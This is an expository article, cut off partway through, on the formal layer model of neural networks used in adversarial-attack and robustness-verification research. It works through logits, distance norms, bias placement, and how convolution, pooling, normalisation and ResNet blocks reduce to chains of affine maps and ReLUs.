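# Neural networks as compositions of affine maps and nonlinearities: the formal model behind adversarial attacks and robustness proofs

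## The layer model and the claim that architecture does not matter

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. Its formula contains constants called parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure sets from example data. An image classifier takes in the intensity of every pixel and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly visible change could make such a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed.

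Papers on adversarial attacks and robustness proofs usually introduce the network with a short formula that describes a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. The first two steps together form an affine map, Wx + b.

Many networks in use do not have this shape. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in a footnote to their version of the formula in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They add that the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its operations, makes no difference to their attacks. That remark can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and we need a few definitions to distinguish them.

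### Images, scores and labels

A grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a vector with hw coordinates, each an intensity between 0 and 1. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels and so have 784 coordinates. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. Inception v3, a network that sorts the photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 coordinates. An image with n coordinates is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and altering the image moves the point.

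The classifier is a function F from Rⁿ to Rᵐ, where m is the number of classes. Its m outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and Carlini and Wagner treat F(x)ᵢ as the probability that the image x belongs to class i. The predicted class, C(x), is the class with the largest output, and C*(x) is the correct class.

The last step inside F is the softmax function. Before that step the network has computed m unrestricted real numbers, the logits, and Z(x) stands for the vector of these, so that F(x) = softmax(Z(x)). The softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

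F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

For instance, logits of 4, 2.5 and 1 become probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. Since the exponential function is increasing, the largest logit always yields the largest probability, so one can find the predicted class from the logits without computing the softmax. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

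Work on robustness therefore often uses those differences directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the margin of the correct class y against another class j as m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x). The margin of the input is the smallest of these differences, which is the correct logit minus the largest other logit. The input is classified correctly if its margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. If the first class is the correct one in the example above, the margin is 1.5, and an attacker has to reduce the difference between the correct logit and another logit by more than that to cause an error.

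### What counts as an attack

Suppose x is an image and t is a class other than the correct one, C*(x). A targeted adversarial example is an image x′ close to x for which C(x′) = t. An untargeted one only needs C(x′) ≠ C*(x). In terms of logits, the untargeted attacker needs a negative margin, while the targeted attacker needs the logit of t to exceed all the others. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks, reasoning that an attacker who can reach every target can also pick the nearest one. Since some targets are harder to reach than others, they report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

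The definition is empty until somebody says what "close" means. Three measures of distance are common, all applied to the difference between x and x′:

- L₀ counts the coordinates that differ. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a change to all three colour values of one pixel counts once.
- L₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
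- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The L₀, L₂ and L∞ distances can give very different measures of the same change. Raising every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a distance of 784 in L₀, 2.8 in L₂ and 0.1 in L∞. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three, so it is the smaller change in L₀ and L₂ but the larger one in L∞. Carlini and Wagner use these distances because earlier work did, and they do not claim that any of the three captures what people see as similar.

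Given a norm, there are two ways to pose the problem. Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces the chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. One can instead fix a perturbation budget ε and ask whether any change within it causes a misclassification. Researchers who want to prove that a network is safe mostly fix a budget. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), for example, seeks to show that the margin against a competing class stays positive for every image within L∞ distance ε of the original.

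What the attacker knows also matters. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers from those who have the training data and the whole network to those who have only collected pairs of inputs and outputs and cannot choose the inputs. Later work mostly uses two terms. A white-box attacker, the kind Carlini and Wagner assume, has full access to the network, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) use the term strictly, for an attacker who submits images and receives labels without probabilities.

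(A trap for anyone reading the older papers: in the 2015 taxonomy "architecture" includes the values of the weights and biases. Carlini and Wagner list architecture and parameters separately, and the argument over their footnote only makes sense if one does the same.)

### The chain, and which part of it moves

Carlini and Wagner write the network as

F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ Fₙ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ F₁

where n now counts layers and has nothing to do with the n coordinates of the image. The small circle stands for composition, which means feeding the result of one function into the next. One reads the line from right to left. The image enters F₁, the output of F₁ enters F₂, and so on until Fₙ delivers the logits and the softmax turns them into probabilities. Each Fᵢ has its own weights and bias, and successive layers may produce vectors of different lengths, provided that each layer accepts what the previous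 one hands over. The formula does rule something out: a layer in the chain receives the output of its immediate predecessor and nothing else.

Strictly, F depends on the parameters θ as well as on x. Carlini and Wagner leave θ out of the notation because in their work the network never changes. Training does the opposite. It holds the images and their correct labels fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the error. The attacker meets the network after training has ended, cannot touch θ, and adjusts x. As Papernot and colleagues put it in their 2015 paper on limitations, attacks take the gradients that would normally update the parameters and use them to update the input. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, describe the same switch: the attacker differentiates with respect to the input instead of the parameters.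 (Someone who tampers with the training data does influence θ, but these papers set that threat aside.)

The 2015 limitations paper uses a toy network to show that a small change in the input can change the output sharply while θ stays fixed. The authors trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output to compute the logical AND of its inputs, with each number rounded to 0 or 1. After training, they varied only the input. At (1, 0.37) the output was 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Raising the second input by 0.06, to 0.43, raised the output to 0.95, which rounds to 1. The correct answer is still 0, because 0.43 rounds to 0.

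### Where the notation came from

Szegedy and colleagues already had a layered formula in 2013. They wrote a network of K layers as nested functions,

φ(x) = φ_K(φ_{K−1}(… φ₁(x; W₁); W₂ …); W_K)

with the trained parameters W₁ to W_K after the semicolons. What they used it for is telling. Their attack does not mention layers: it requires a classifier, a continuous loss function that measures its error, and an optimisation routine. The nested formula appears only afterwards, where they bound how far each layer can stretch a small change and multiply the bounds to get one for the whole network. So the attack treated the network as a single function from the start, and it was the attempt to guarantee stability that had to open it up.

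The letters F and Z come from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They proposed defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier copy of itself. The method divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, so they needed separate symbols for the logits and the softmax output. Carlini and Wagner adopted this notation when they set out to break the defence. Meanwhile, Papernot and Grosse, with their co-authors, wrote the layers as nested functions f₁ to fₙ with parameters θ₁ to θₙ, much as Szegedy's group had done. Carlini and Wagner instead joined the layers with the composition symbol ∘ and stated what a layer computes, though they put the bias outside the activation function, where most authors put it inside.

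The formula has hardly changed since. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) begins its definition by stating that a neural network "typically refers to a composition of affine transformations and activation functions". Carlini and Wagner had also used the word "typically" and attached their footnote to it.

### The footnote

In the footnote they observe that most simple networks have this "simple linear structure". They must mean that the layers are arranged in a line, since the functions themselves are not linear. They give ResNet and Inception as examples of more sophisticated networks with more complicated structures. ResNet adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and Inception sends its input through several parallel branches. They then claim that "the network architecture does not impact our attacks", but they give no argument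 for this and do not return to it.

On the most modest reading, the claim means only that one can run the attack algorithm on a ResNet without rewriting it. The attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a penalty that depends on the network only through the logits. The penalty is positive as long as some other logit exceeds that of the target class. Carlini and Wagner's published code, *nn robust attacks*, requires a model with a function that returns the outputs before the softmax, along with the image size, the number of colour channels and the number of labels. It does not require a list of layers. The search also needs derivatives of the logits, but the underlying software library computes those for whatever operations the user has put together.

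Papernot and colleagues had stated such a condition explicitly the year before. Their saliency-map attack, which changes the most influential pixels, requires only that the network have no cycles and that its activation functions be differentiable. However, Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on Inception v3 because it searches over pairs of input coordinates, and each step would have to examine about 2³⁶ pairs for images of the size that network takes. The obstacle was the number of coordinates in the image, so the attack would have been just as impractical on a plain chain of layers with the same input.

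A bolder reading is that the attack succeeds whatever the architecture. This is an empirical claim, and the paper tests it on only three networks. Two are small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, built to the same plan with different layer widths. The third is Inception v3. The authors name ResNet but did not attack one. Their attacks reached the chosen label for all 1,000 images tried on each network, but they counted a success "no matter how much change was required". This is a weak test, because if the network assigns the label t to any image, that image solves the problem at some distance, and the search only has to find one. An architecture could double the distance required and leave the success rate at 100%, so a claim about robustness has to state a limit on the change. The distances are more informative than the success rate.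 For a random target, the mean L₂ change was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on Inception v3. However, these figures come from different data and image sizes, and the authors caution against comparing models directly, so the figures cannot show whether architecture matters.

The sentence could also mean that a single adversarial example will fool networks of many designs. Researchers call this transfer, and they measure it between pairs of networks. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one of six small MNIST classifiers and fed them to the other five, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. Papernot and colleagues report the result closest to the footnote's wording in their black-box study. They trained a substitute network on labels obtained from the target, then used adversarial examples made for the substitute to attack the target. The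 type, number and size of the substitute's layers had "relatively little impact" on success. Against a network hosted by the company MetaMind, 84.24% of their examples transferred, so transfer was not universal. Carlini and Wagner tested transfer between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, but both had the same architecture, so the test does not show whether design matters. Nearly all of their examples transferred once they required the target logit to lead the others by about 20, and fewer did with a smaller lead.

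None of these claims implies the next. An attacker can run a gradient search on any differentiable network, but the search may find no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Every network could also have adversarial examples that fool no other network. Black-box attackers depend on transfer because it does not require running the search on the target. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly has separate headings for white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability.

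Carlini and Wagner needed only the claim about the algorithm for their purpose. Defensive distillation was supposed to protect any feed-forward network, and they offered their attacks as a benchmark for future defences, so the attacks had to run on any network a defender might choose. They showed by experiment that distillation fails, using distilled versions of the two small networks. They then broke it again with examples transferred from an undistilled network. They measured the transfer rate and found that the target logit had to exceed the next-largest logit by 40 before every example transferred.

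## What a single layer computes

The composition F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁ gives the order in which the layers act. A single layer usually has the form σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function. This form covers many of the operations in image classifiers, including some that look nothing like matrix multiplication.

### One coordinate at a time

If W has r rows and s columns, the layer turns s numbers into r numbers. Row i of W and the i-th entry of b together define a unit, or neuron, which computes

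aᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + … + Wᵢₛxₛ + bᵢ and then hᵢ = σ(aᵢ)

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the vector *a* the preactivation and stresses that σ acts on each of its components independently, so only the matrix mixes coordinates. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls such activation functions local. The softmax is global, since each of its outputs depends on all the inputs.

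Such a layer has rs weights and r biases. The example network in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* has four inputs, three hidden layers of five units and one output, so it has 25 + 30 + 30 + 6 = 91 parameters.

A smaller network is easier to follow by hand. It takes an image of two pixels, has two hidden units and sorts its input into two classes. Its parameters, with each inner bracket standing for a row, are

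W₁ = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], b₁ = (0, −1)

W₂ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], b₂ = (0, 0.5)

The activation function after the first affine map is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. No activation function follows the second affine map, so its outputs are the logits.

For the input x = (0.6, 0.3), the first hidden unit computes 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the second computes 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1. After ReLU, the hidden values are (0.3, 0). The logits are 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for class 1 and −0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.2 for class 2. The logit for class 1 is larger by 0.1, so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.525 for class 1 and 0.475 for class 2.

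The hidden units of a network this small are easy to interpret. The first, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is positive when the first pixel is brighter than the second. The second, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is positive when the two pixel values sum to more than 1. Units in trained networks are seldom this easy to describe, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Why affine layers alone are not enough

Suppose we leave out the ReLU. Substituting the first layer into the second gives

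W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is again a matrix times x plus a fixed vector. Repeating the step absorbs a third layer, then a fourth, so a hundred affine layers in a row compute nothing that one could not.

In the example, W₂W₁ = [[0, −2], [0, 2]] and the combined bias is (1, −0.5). The logits become 1 − 2x₂ and 2x₂ − 0.5. They no longer depend on the first pixel, and the boundary between the classes is the straight line x₂ = 0.375.

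With the ReLU in place, the margin of class 1 is 2(h₁ − h₂) − 0.5, so the boundary lies where h₁ − h₂ = 0.25. Where the second unit is off, the boundary is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.25. Where both units are on, it is the line x₂ = 0.375. The two pieces meet at (0.625, 0.375), forming a bend that no single affine map could produce.

*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) attributes nonlinear behaviour to the interaction between the bias and the activation function. A unit of the form a(x − b) bends at b, so the bias determines where the bend goes. The paper shows that, in a continuous setting, linear combinations of such shifted ReLUs can represent any function on the real line. A ReLU network without biases is much more limited because doubling its input doubles every logit, so scaling an image's brightness by a constant factor could never change the predicted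 class.

### Slope and saturation

Carlini and Wagner list tanh, sigmoid, ReLU and ELU as common activation functions and focus on ReLU, the most widely used at the time. GELU became widely used later, for instance in the 2018 language model BERT.

For an attacker, these functions differ mainly in their slope. If a small change to the input moves a preactivation by d, the unit's output moves by about d times the slope at that point. A function saturates where its slope approaches zero, and a small change there barely affects the unit's output.

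| Function | Formula | Slope at −2 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 | Saturates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | on the left, exactly |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | on both sides |
| tanh | (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.071 | 1 | 0.071 | on both sides |
| ELU | t if t > 0, otherwise eᵗ − 1 | 0.135 | 1 | 1 | on the left, gradually |
| GELU | t·Φ(t) | −0.085 | 0.5 | 1.085 | on the left, after a dip |

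(Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. ELU also has an adjustable constant, here set to 1.)

Since tanh(t) = 2·sigmoid(2t) − 1, either function can replace the other if the weights and biases are adjusted to match. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds a quarter, so along a path through ten sigmoid layers, the slopes alone multiply the path's contribution to the derivative by less than one in a million, and the weights have to compensate for this reduction.

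ReLU does not shrink changes to positive inputs, which it copies, but it is flat for negative inputs. In the example, the second hidden unit has a preactivation of −0.1, so a change to x affects the logits through that unit only if it raises the sum of the two pixels by more than 0.1. ELU lets some change through for negative inputs. Unlike the others, GELU is not monotonic. It falls slightly as t rises towards about −0.75, then climbs, and its slope briefly exceeds 1.

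The amount of saturation depends on the preactivations as well as on the function. Papernot and colleagues, who used the sigmoid in the hidden layer of their AND network, note that it is almost linear around 0. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that people carefully tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in this range. A trained sigmoid network may therefore be much more linear than the shape of the sigmoid curve suggests.

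### Where the bias goes

The formula for a layer in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper differs from the one above. With θᵢ for the weights and θ̂ᵢ for the bias, it reads

Fᵢ(x) = σ(θᵢ·x) + θ̂ᵢ

The formula moves the bias outside the activation function. It also applies the activation function at every layer up to and including the n-th, which puts one between the last layer's weights and the logits.

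Both differences matter if one reads the line literally. In the worked network, the first layer then gives ReLU(0.3, 0.9) + (0, −1) = (0.3, −0.1). Multiplying by W₂ gives (0.4, −0.4), ReLU turns this into (0.4, 0), and adding b₂ gives logits of (0.4, 0.5). The answer is now class 2, although the weights, biases and image are unchanged.

The activation on the last layer causes the switch. Without it, the logits would be (0.4, 0.1) and class 1 would still win. The ReLU replaces −0.4 with 0, so adding the bias of 0.5 gives a second logit of 0.5 instead of 0.1. In the literal form with ReLU, no logit can fall below its own bias, because the quantity added to the bias is never negative.

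Putting the bias outside the ReLU also restricts where a first-layer unit can switch on. A unit switches on where the argument of its ReLU crosses zero. With the bias inside, the second unit of the example switches on along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cuts the square of possible images in half. With the bias outside, the line is x₁ + x₂ = 0, whatever the bias. Because pixel values are never negative, this line touches the square only at the origin, which is the all-black image. The unit is on for every other image, so it adds no bend to the function on the square.

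In any first layer of this form, all boundaries likewise pass through the origin. Deeper layers are less restricted, because multiplying out θᵢ₊₁(σ(θᵢ·x) + θ̂ᵢ) leaves the fixed term θᵢ₊₁θ̂ᵢ inside the next activation function, where it acts as an inner bias. But this term has to be a combination of the columns of θᵢ₊₁, which can exclude some biases, for example when the next layer has more units than the current one.

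A standard way to give the first layer a bias is to add a node whose output is always 1, so that the weight attached to it acts as the bias. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) includes such nodes in its networks. In the example, extending the image to (0.6, 0.3, 1) and the second row of W₁ to (1, 1, −1) gives a product of −0.1, as before. Another unit can compute ReLU(1) = 1 to pass the constant to the next layer. The attacker must not be allowed to change the extra coordinate.

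Carlini and Wagner probably did not mean any of this. Moving one bracket puts the bias inside the ReLU, and they write the layer that way, as ReLU(A·x + b), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They also say that only "some layers" involve ReLU, so the last layer could be one without it. Omitting ReLU from the last layer is the usual convention. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) both put the bias inside and end the network with an affine map. Bollig gets the same effect by giving every layer an activation function and letting the last one be the identity.

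The 2016 version still spread. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IWA*, present new attacks and define a layer with the bias outside the activation function. Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, use the same chain and nearly the same symbols but put the bias inside. Their formula still has an activation function in the last layer, although the detector they built has two ReLU layers followed by an ordinary softmax layer. Even with the bias in the right place, a ReLU in the last layer makes the classes tie when all the logits are negative, because it sets them all to zero.

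The slip doesn't affect an attack, which needs only the logits of the finished network. But a verifier built from the printed formula would prove properties of a different function.

### Convolution as a matrix

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers instead of giving every unit its own weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is still an affine map, which is easiest to see in one dimension.

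Take a row of four pixels and a kernel (k₁, k₂, k₃). To get four outputs, one pads the row with a zero at each end. The i-th output is then k₁xᵢ₋₁ + k₂xᵢ + k₃xᵢ₊₁, and the four sums together amount to multiplying x by the matrix

```
k₂  k₃  0   0
k₁  k₂  k₃  0
0   k₁  k₂  k₃
0   0   k₁  k₂
```

With the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and the pixels (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the outputs are (0.2, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8). The middle two outputs mark the jump in brightness. The outer two are nonzero because the padding has the same value as a black pixel.

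Six of the matrix's sixteen entries are zero, and the other ten take only three different values. A convolutional layer is therefore a fully connected layer in which most weights must be zero and many of the rest must be equal. Every position also uses the same bias.

On real images the repetition is enormous. Consider a layer with 3 × 3 kernels that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and produces 64 channels, each channel being a grid of outputs from one kernel. A kernel covers three colours, so it has 27 weights, and the layer has 64 × 27 = 1,728. With padding that preserves the size of the image, the layer maps 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers to 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536. Its matrix has 65,536 × 3,072 entries, about 201 million. Fewer than 1% of these, 1,696,512 to be exact, hold a kernel weight, and each weight appears between 961 and 1,024 times. (The weight at the centre of a kernel appears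 at every position. The others drop out along one or two edges of the image.)

Because that matrix exists, any argument that holds for all affine maps also holds for convolutions, even though no software library would store the matrix. The attacker faces the same kind of function as before.

### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink a grid by replacing each small block of values with one number. Average pooling takes the mean of each block, which is a linear operation, so it can be combined with an affine map directly before or after it into a single affine map. For four values in blocks of two, its matrix is [[½, ½, 0, 0], [0, 0, ½, ½]] and its bias is zero.

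Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, and it is not affine. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a maximum of 1. An affine map that gave 1 for both would also have to give 1 for their midpoint, (½, ½), whose maximum is ½. But one can build the operation from ReLU:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger, ReLU adds exactly the difference. If b is larger, it adds nothing.

The formula max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b requires b to pass through the activation function unchanged, but ReLU sets negative values to zero. Bollig therefore gives a network that splits b into ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The first layer has three units, with weight matrix [[1, −1], [0, 1], [0, −1]] and no bias, and the second adds the first two results and subtracts the third. When max pooling follows a ReLU layer, its inputs are never negative, so ReLU(b) = b and two units are enough. For a block of four, the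 network takes the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results.

Bollig also gives a second set of weights for the same layout. With these weights, the network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It comes close to the maximum on these three inputs, but this would be hard to guess from the weights alone, and the results don't show how close it comes on other inputs.

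### Operations that change after training

Dropout and batch normalisation act differently in training and in use, and only the second form matters to an attacker.

Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Carlini and Wagner dropped values with a probability of 0.5, Debicha and colleagues with 0.2. In the common version, training also divides the surviving values by the probability of surviving, which keeps the average the same. At test time dropout then does nothing: it is the identity function and one can delete it from the chain. (A network that left dropout on would return different logits each time for the same image, and would no longer be a function of x in the sense of the chain.)

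Batch normalisation rescales each preactivation. In training it subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, so the result for one image depends on which others happen to be in the batch. After training, fixed estimates of the mean μ and the variance v take the place of the batch values. For a preactivation a the operation is then

γ(a − μ)/√(v + c) + β

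where γ and β are trained parameters and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All of these are fixed numbers. Writing s for γ/√(v + c) and inserting a = w·x + b, where w is the unit's row of weights, we get

(s·w)·x + s(b − μ) + β

This is an ordinary unit with weights s·w and bias s(b − μ) + β.

The second hidden unit of the worked network, with weights (1, 1) and bias −1, provides a check. Suppose μ = −0.2, v = 0.04, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and ignore c. Then s = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the new weights are (2.5, 2.5) and the new bias is 2.5 × (−0.8) + 0.1 = −1.9. At x = (0.6, 0.3) the new unit gives 2.5 × 0.9 − 1.9 = 0.35. Applying the steps separately gives the same value, since the old preactivation of −0.1 becomes 0.5 after normalisation, 0.25 after multiplication by γ and 0.35 after adding β.

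After training, batch normalisation folds into the preceding affine map if it comes before the activation function, and into the next one if it comes after. The network therefore has an exact equivalent without batch normalisation.

### Normalisation that does not fold

Layer normalisation has an almost identical formula, but it computes the mean and variance from the coordinates of the vector it is normalising. These change with every input, so there is no fixed s to multiply into the weights. Subtracting the mean is still linear, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the operation non-affine.

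No affine map Wx + b can reproduce layer normalisation, as an example with two coordinates shows. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so layer normalisation, without its trained scale and shift, returns (−1, 1). It returns the same for (2, 6). An affine map that takes the same value at these two points is constant on the whole line through them, but layer normalisation sends (−1, −3), which is also on that line, to (1, −1).

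Local response normalisation, which the image classifier AlexNet used in 2012, is also not affine, for a similar reason. It squares the values at the same position in a channel and its neighbours, adds a constant to their weighted sum, raises the result to a power, and divides the channel's original value by it. With a single channel and the constant, weight and power all set to 1, it turns a into a/(1 + a²). This function sends 0 to 0, 1 to 0.5 and 2 to 0.4, but an affine map with the same first two values would send 2 to 1.

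Both operations are smooth as long as the constants keep the divisor away from zero, so a gradient attack can pass through them without special treatment. But they do not fit the form σ(Wx + b) with a local σ, because each output depends on several preactivations. They must be separate layers in the chain, like the softmax.

### Two networks read as chains

The two small networks that Carlini and Wagner trained contain most of these parts. Their paper lists the layers, kernel sizes and numbers of channels or units, but not whether the convolutions pad the image. The sizes below assume no padding, so each 3 × 3 convolution removes one pixel from each side of its input.

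| Layer | In the chain | Values out, MNIST | Values out, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 28 × 28 = 784 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| Convolution + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 26 × 26 × 32 | 30 × 30 × 64 |
| Convolution + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 24 × 24 × 32 | 28 × 28 × 64 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | pairwise maxima | 12 × 12 × 32 | 14 × 14 × 64 |
| Convolution + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 10 × 10 × 64 | 12 × 12 × 128 |
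| Convolution + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 8 × 8 × 64 | 10 × 10 × 128 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | pairwise maxima | 4 × 4 × 64 | 5 × 5 × 128 |
| Fully connected + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 200 | 256 |
| Fully connected + ReLU | affine map, ReLU | 200 | 256 |
| Softmax | affine map, softmax | 10 | 10 |

With A₁ to A₇ for the affine maps and P for max pooling, both networks are

softmax ∘ A₇ ∘ ReLU ∘ A₆ ∘ ReLU ∘ A₅ ∘ P ∘ ReLU ∘ A₄ ∘ ReLU ∘ A₃ ∘ P ∘ ReLU ∘ A₂ ∘ ReLU ∘ A₁

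The last row of the published list is labeled only "Softmax" and has ten outputs. Getting from 200 or 256 values to ten requires an affine map, and no ReLU is listed there. So the networks follow the usual convention for the last layer, and only the formula departs from it. Dropout is listed with the training settings rather than the layers, which suits an attacker's purposes because it is not applied once the network is trained.

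With these sizes, the MNIST network has 312,202 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network has 1,147,978. The first fully connected layer is only one of seven affine maps in each network, but it contains about two thirds of the MNIST network's parameters and 71% of the CIFAR-10 network's. Size-preserving padding would leave the kernels unchanged but enlarge that layer, raising the totals to 734,602 and 2,425,930.

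## ResNet, Inception and transformers in the layer model

The two small networks that Carlini and Wagner trained are plain chains, in which each layer takes only the previous layer's output. Their footnote mentions ResNet and Inception as more complicated networks, where some operations combine the results of several earlier layers. One can still rewrite ResNet and Inception v3 as chains of affine maps and ReLUs that return the same logits for every image. This does not work for transformers, because they multiply values computed from the input by one another.

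### Computation graphs

A computation graph describes all of these networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, define it as a finite directed graph without cycles. Its input nodes hold the input, its parameter nodes hold fixed vectors, and its operator nodes do the computing. Each operator node i has an ordered list of parents, which are the nodes whose results it uses, and a function Hᵢ. Its result is

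hᵢ = Hᵢ(results of the parents of i)

Nodes with no outgoing edges produce the output. Because the graph has no cycles, we can order the nodes so that each comes after its parents and compute them in that order.

The expression ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 can be drawn as a graph with four operator nodes in a row, which multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU and add 3. For x = 2, the results are 4, 3, 3 and 6. The chain F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁ has the same shape. Each layer has one parent, apart from its own parameters, and passes its result to one successor. In a residual network, some nodes have two parents because they add the result of a few layers to a value from before those layers.

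Any computation graph can be written as a composition if each step computes one node and copies all the earlier results that later nodes still need. Every step then depends only on the one before it. The layer formula is restrictive only because it also requires each step to be an affine map followed by an activation function. The copying must meet this requirement too, so in a ReLU network, a copied number has to get through max(0, t) unchanged.

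### A residual block as two plain layers

ResNet comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who wanted to train much deeper networks than had been practical. Its basic block has two layers and a shortcut, which adds the block's input to the output of the second layer just before the last ReLU:

y = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ + x)

Batch normalisation follows each convolution in the original, and here it is already folded into the weights and biases.

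The input x is never negative, because it comes out of the previous block's last ReLU. (The first block gets its input from a max pooling layer that follows a ReLU.) ReLU leaves such numbers alone, so copying them is easy. The first layer gets one extra unit for each coordinate of x, which only copies it, and the second layer adds the copies back in:

h = ReLU([W₁; I]x + [b₁; 0])

y = ReLU([W₂, I]h + b₂)

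Here I is the identity matrix, a semicolon stacks matrices vertically, and a comma puts them side by side. These are two ordinary layers with no shortcut.

Take x = (2, 1), W₁ = [1, −1], W₂ = [−3; 1] and zero biases. In the residual form, the hidden unit computes 2 − 1 = 1, and W₂ turns this into (−3, 1). Adding x gives (−1, 2), and the last ReLU gives (0, 2). In the plain form, the matrices are

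[W₁; I] = [[1, −1], [1, 0], [0, 1]] and [W₂, I] = [[−3, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]]

The hidden values are (1, 2, 1), where the last two copy x. The second layer computes −3 + 2 = −1 and 1 + 1 = 2, and ReLU again gives (0, 2).

*RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies this rewriting to trained ResNets, mainly to make them faster and easier to prune. In a convolutional layer, the copying unit is a kernel whose only nonzero weight is a 1 at its centre on the matching channel. RMNet keeps batch normalisation and sets its constants so that the copied channels pass through unchanged.

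Without the skip connection, the plain version of a residual block needs a wider hidden layer. A block in the first stage of the 34-layer ResNet has two 3 × 3 convolutions, each with 64 input and 64 output channels, for a total of 73,728 weights. The plain version has 128 hidden channels and 147,456 weights. Of the additional weights, 128 equal 1 and the rest equal 0.

### Projections, bottlenecks and signed values

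A few ResNet blocks halve the height and width of the grid and double the number of channels, so x no longer has the same size as the output of the second layer. In most of their ImageNet networks, He and colleagues then multiply x by a matrix W_s, which they call a projection shortcut. It is a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, so it moves two positions at a time. The only change to the plain version is that W_s replaces I in the second layer, giving [W₂, W_s]. The copying units can ignore three quarters of the positions in x, since a 1 × 1 kernel with stride 2 never uses them. He and colleagues also tested filling the missing channels with zeros, which amounts to a W_s that selects positions and has rows of zeros.

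Deeper ResNets use bottleneck blocks with three layers. The first reduces the number of channels, the second applies 3 × 3 kernels to this smaller number, and the third restores the original number. The plain version has to carry x through two hidden layers:

[W₁; I], then [[W₂, 0], [0, I]], then [W₃, I]

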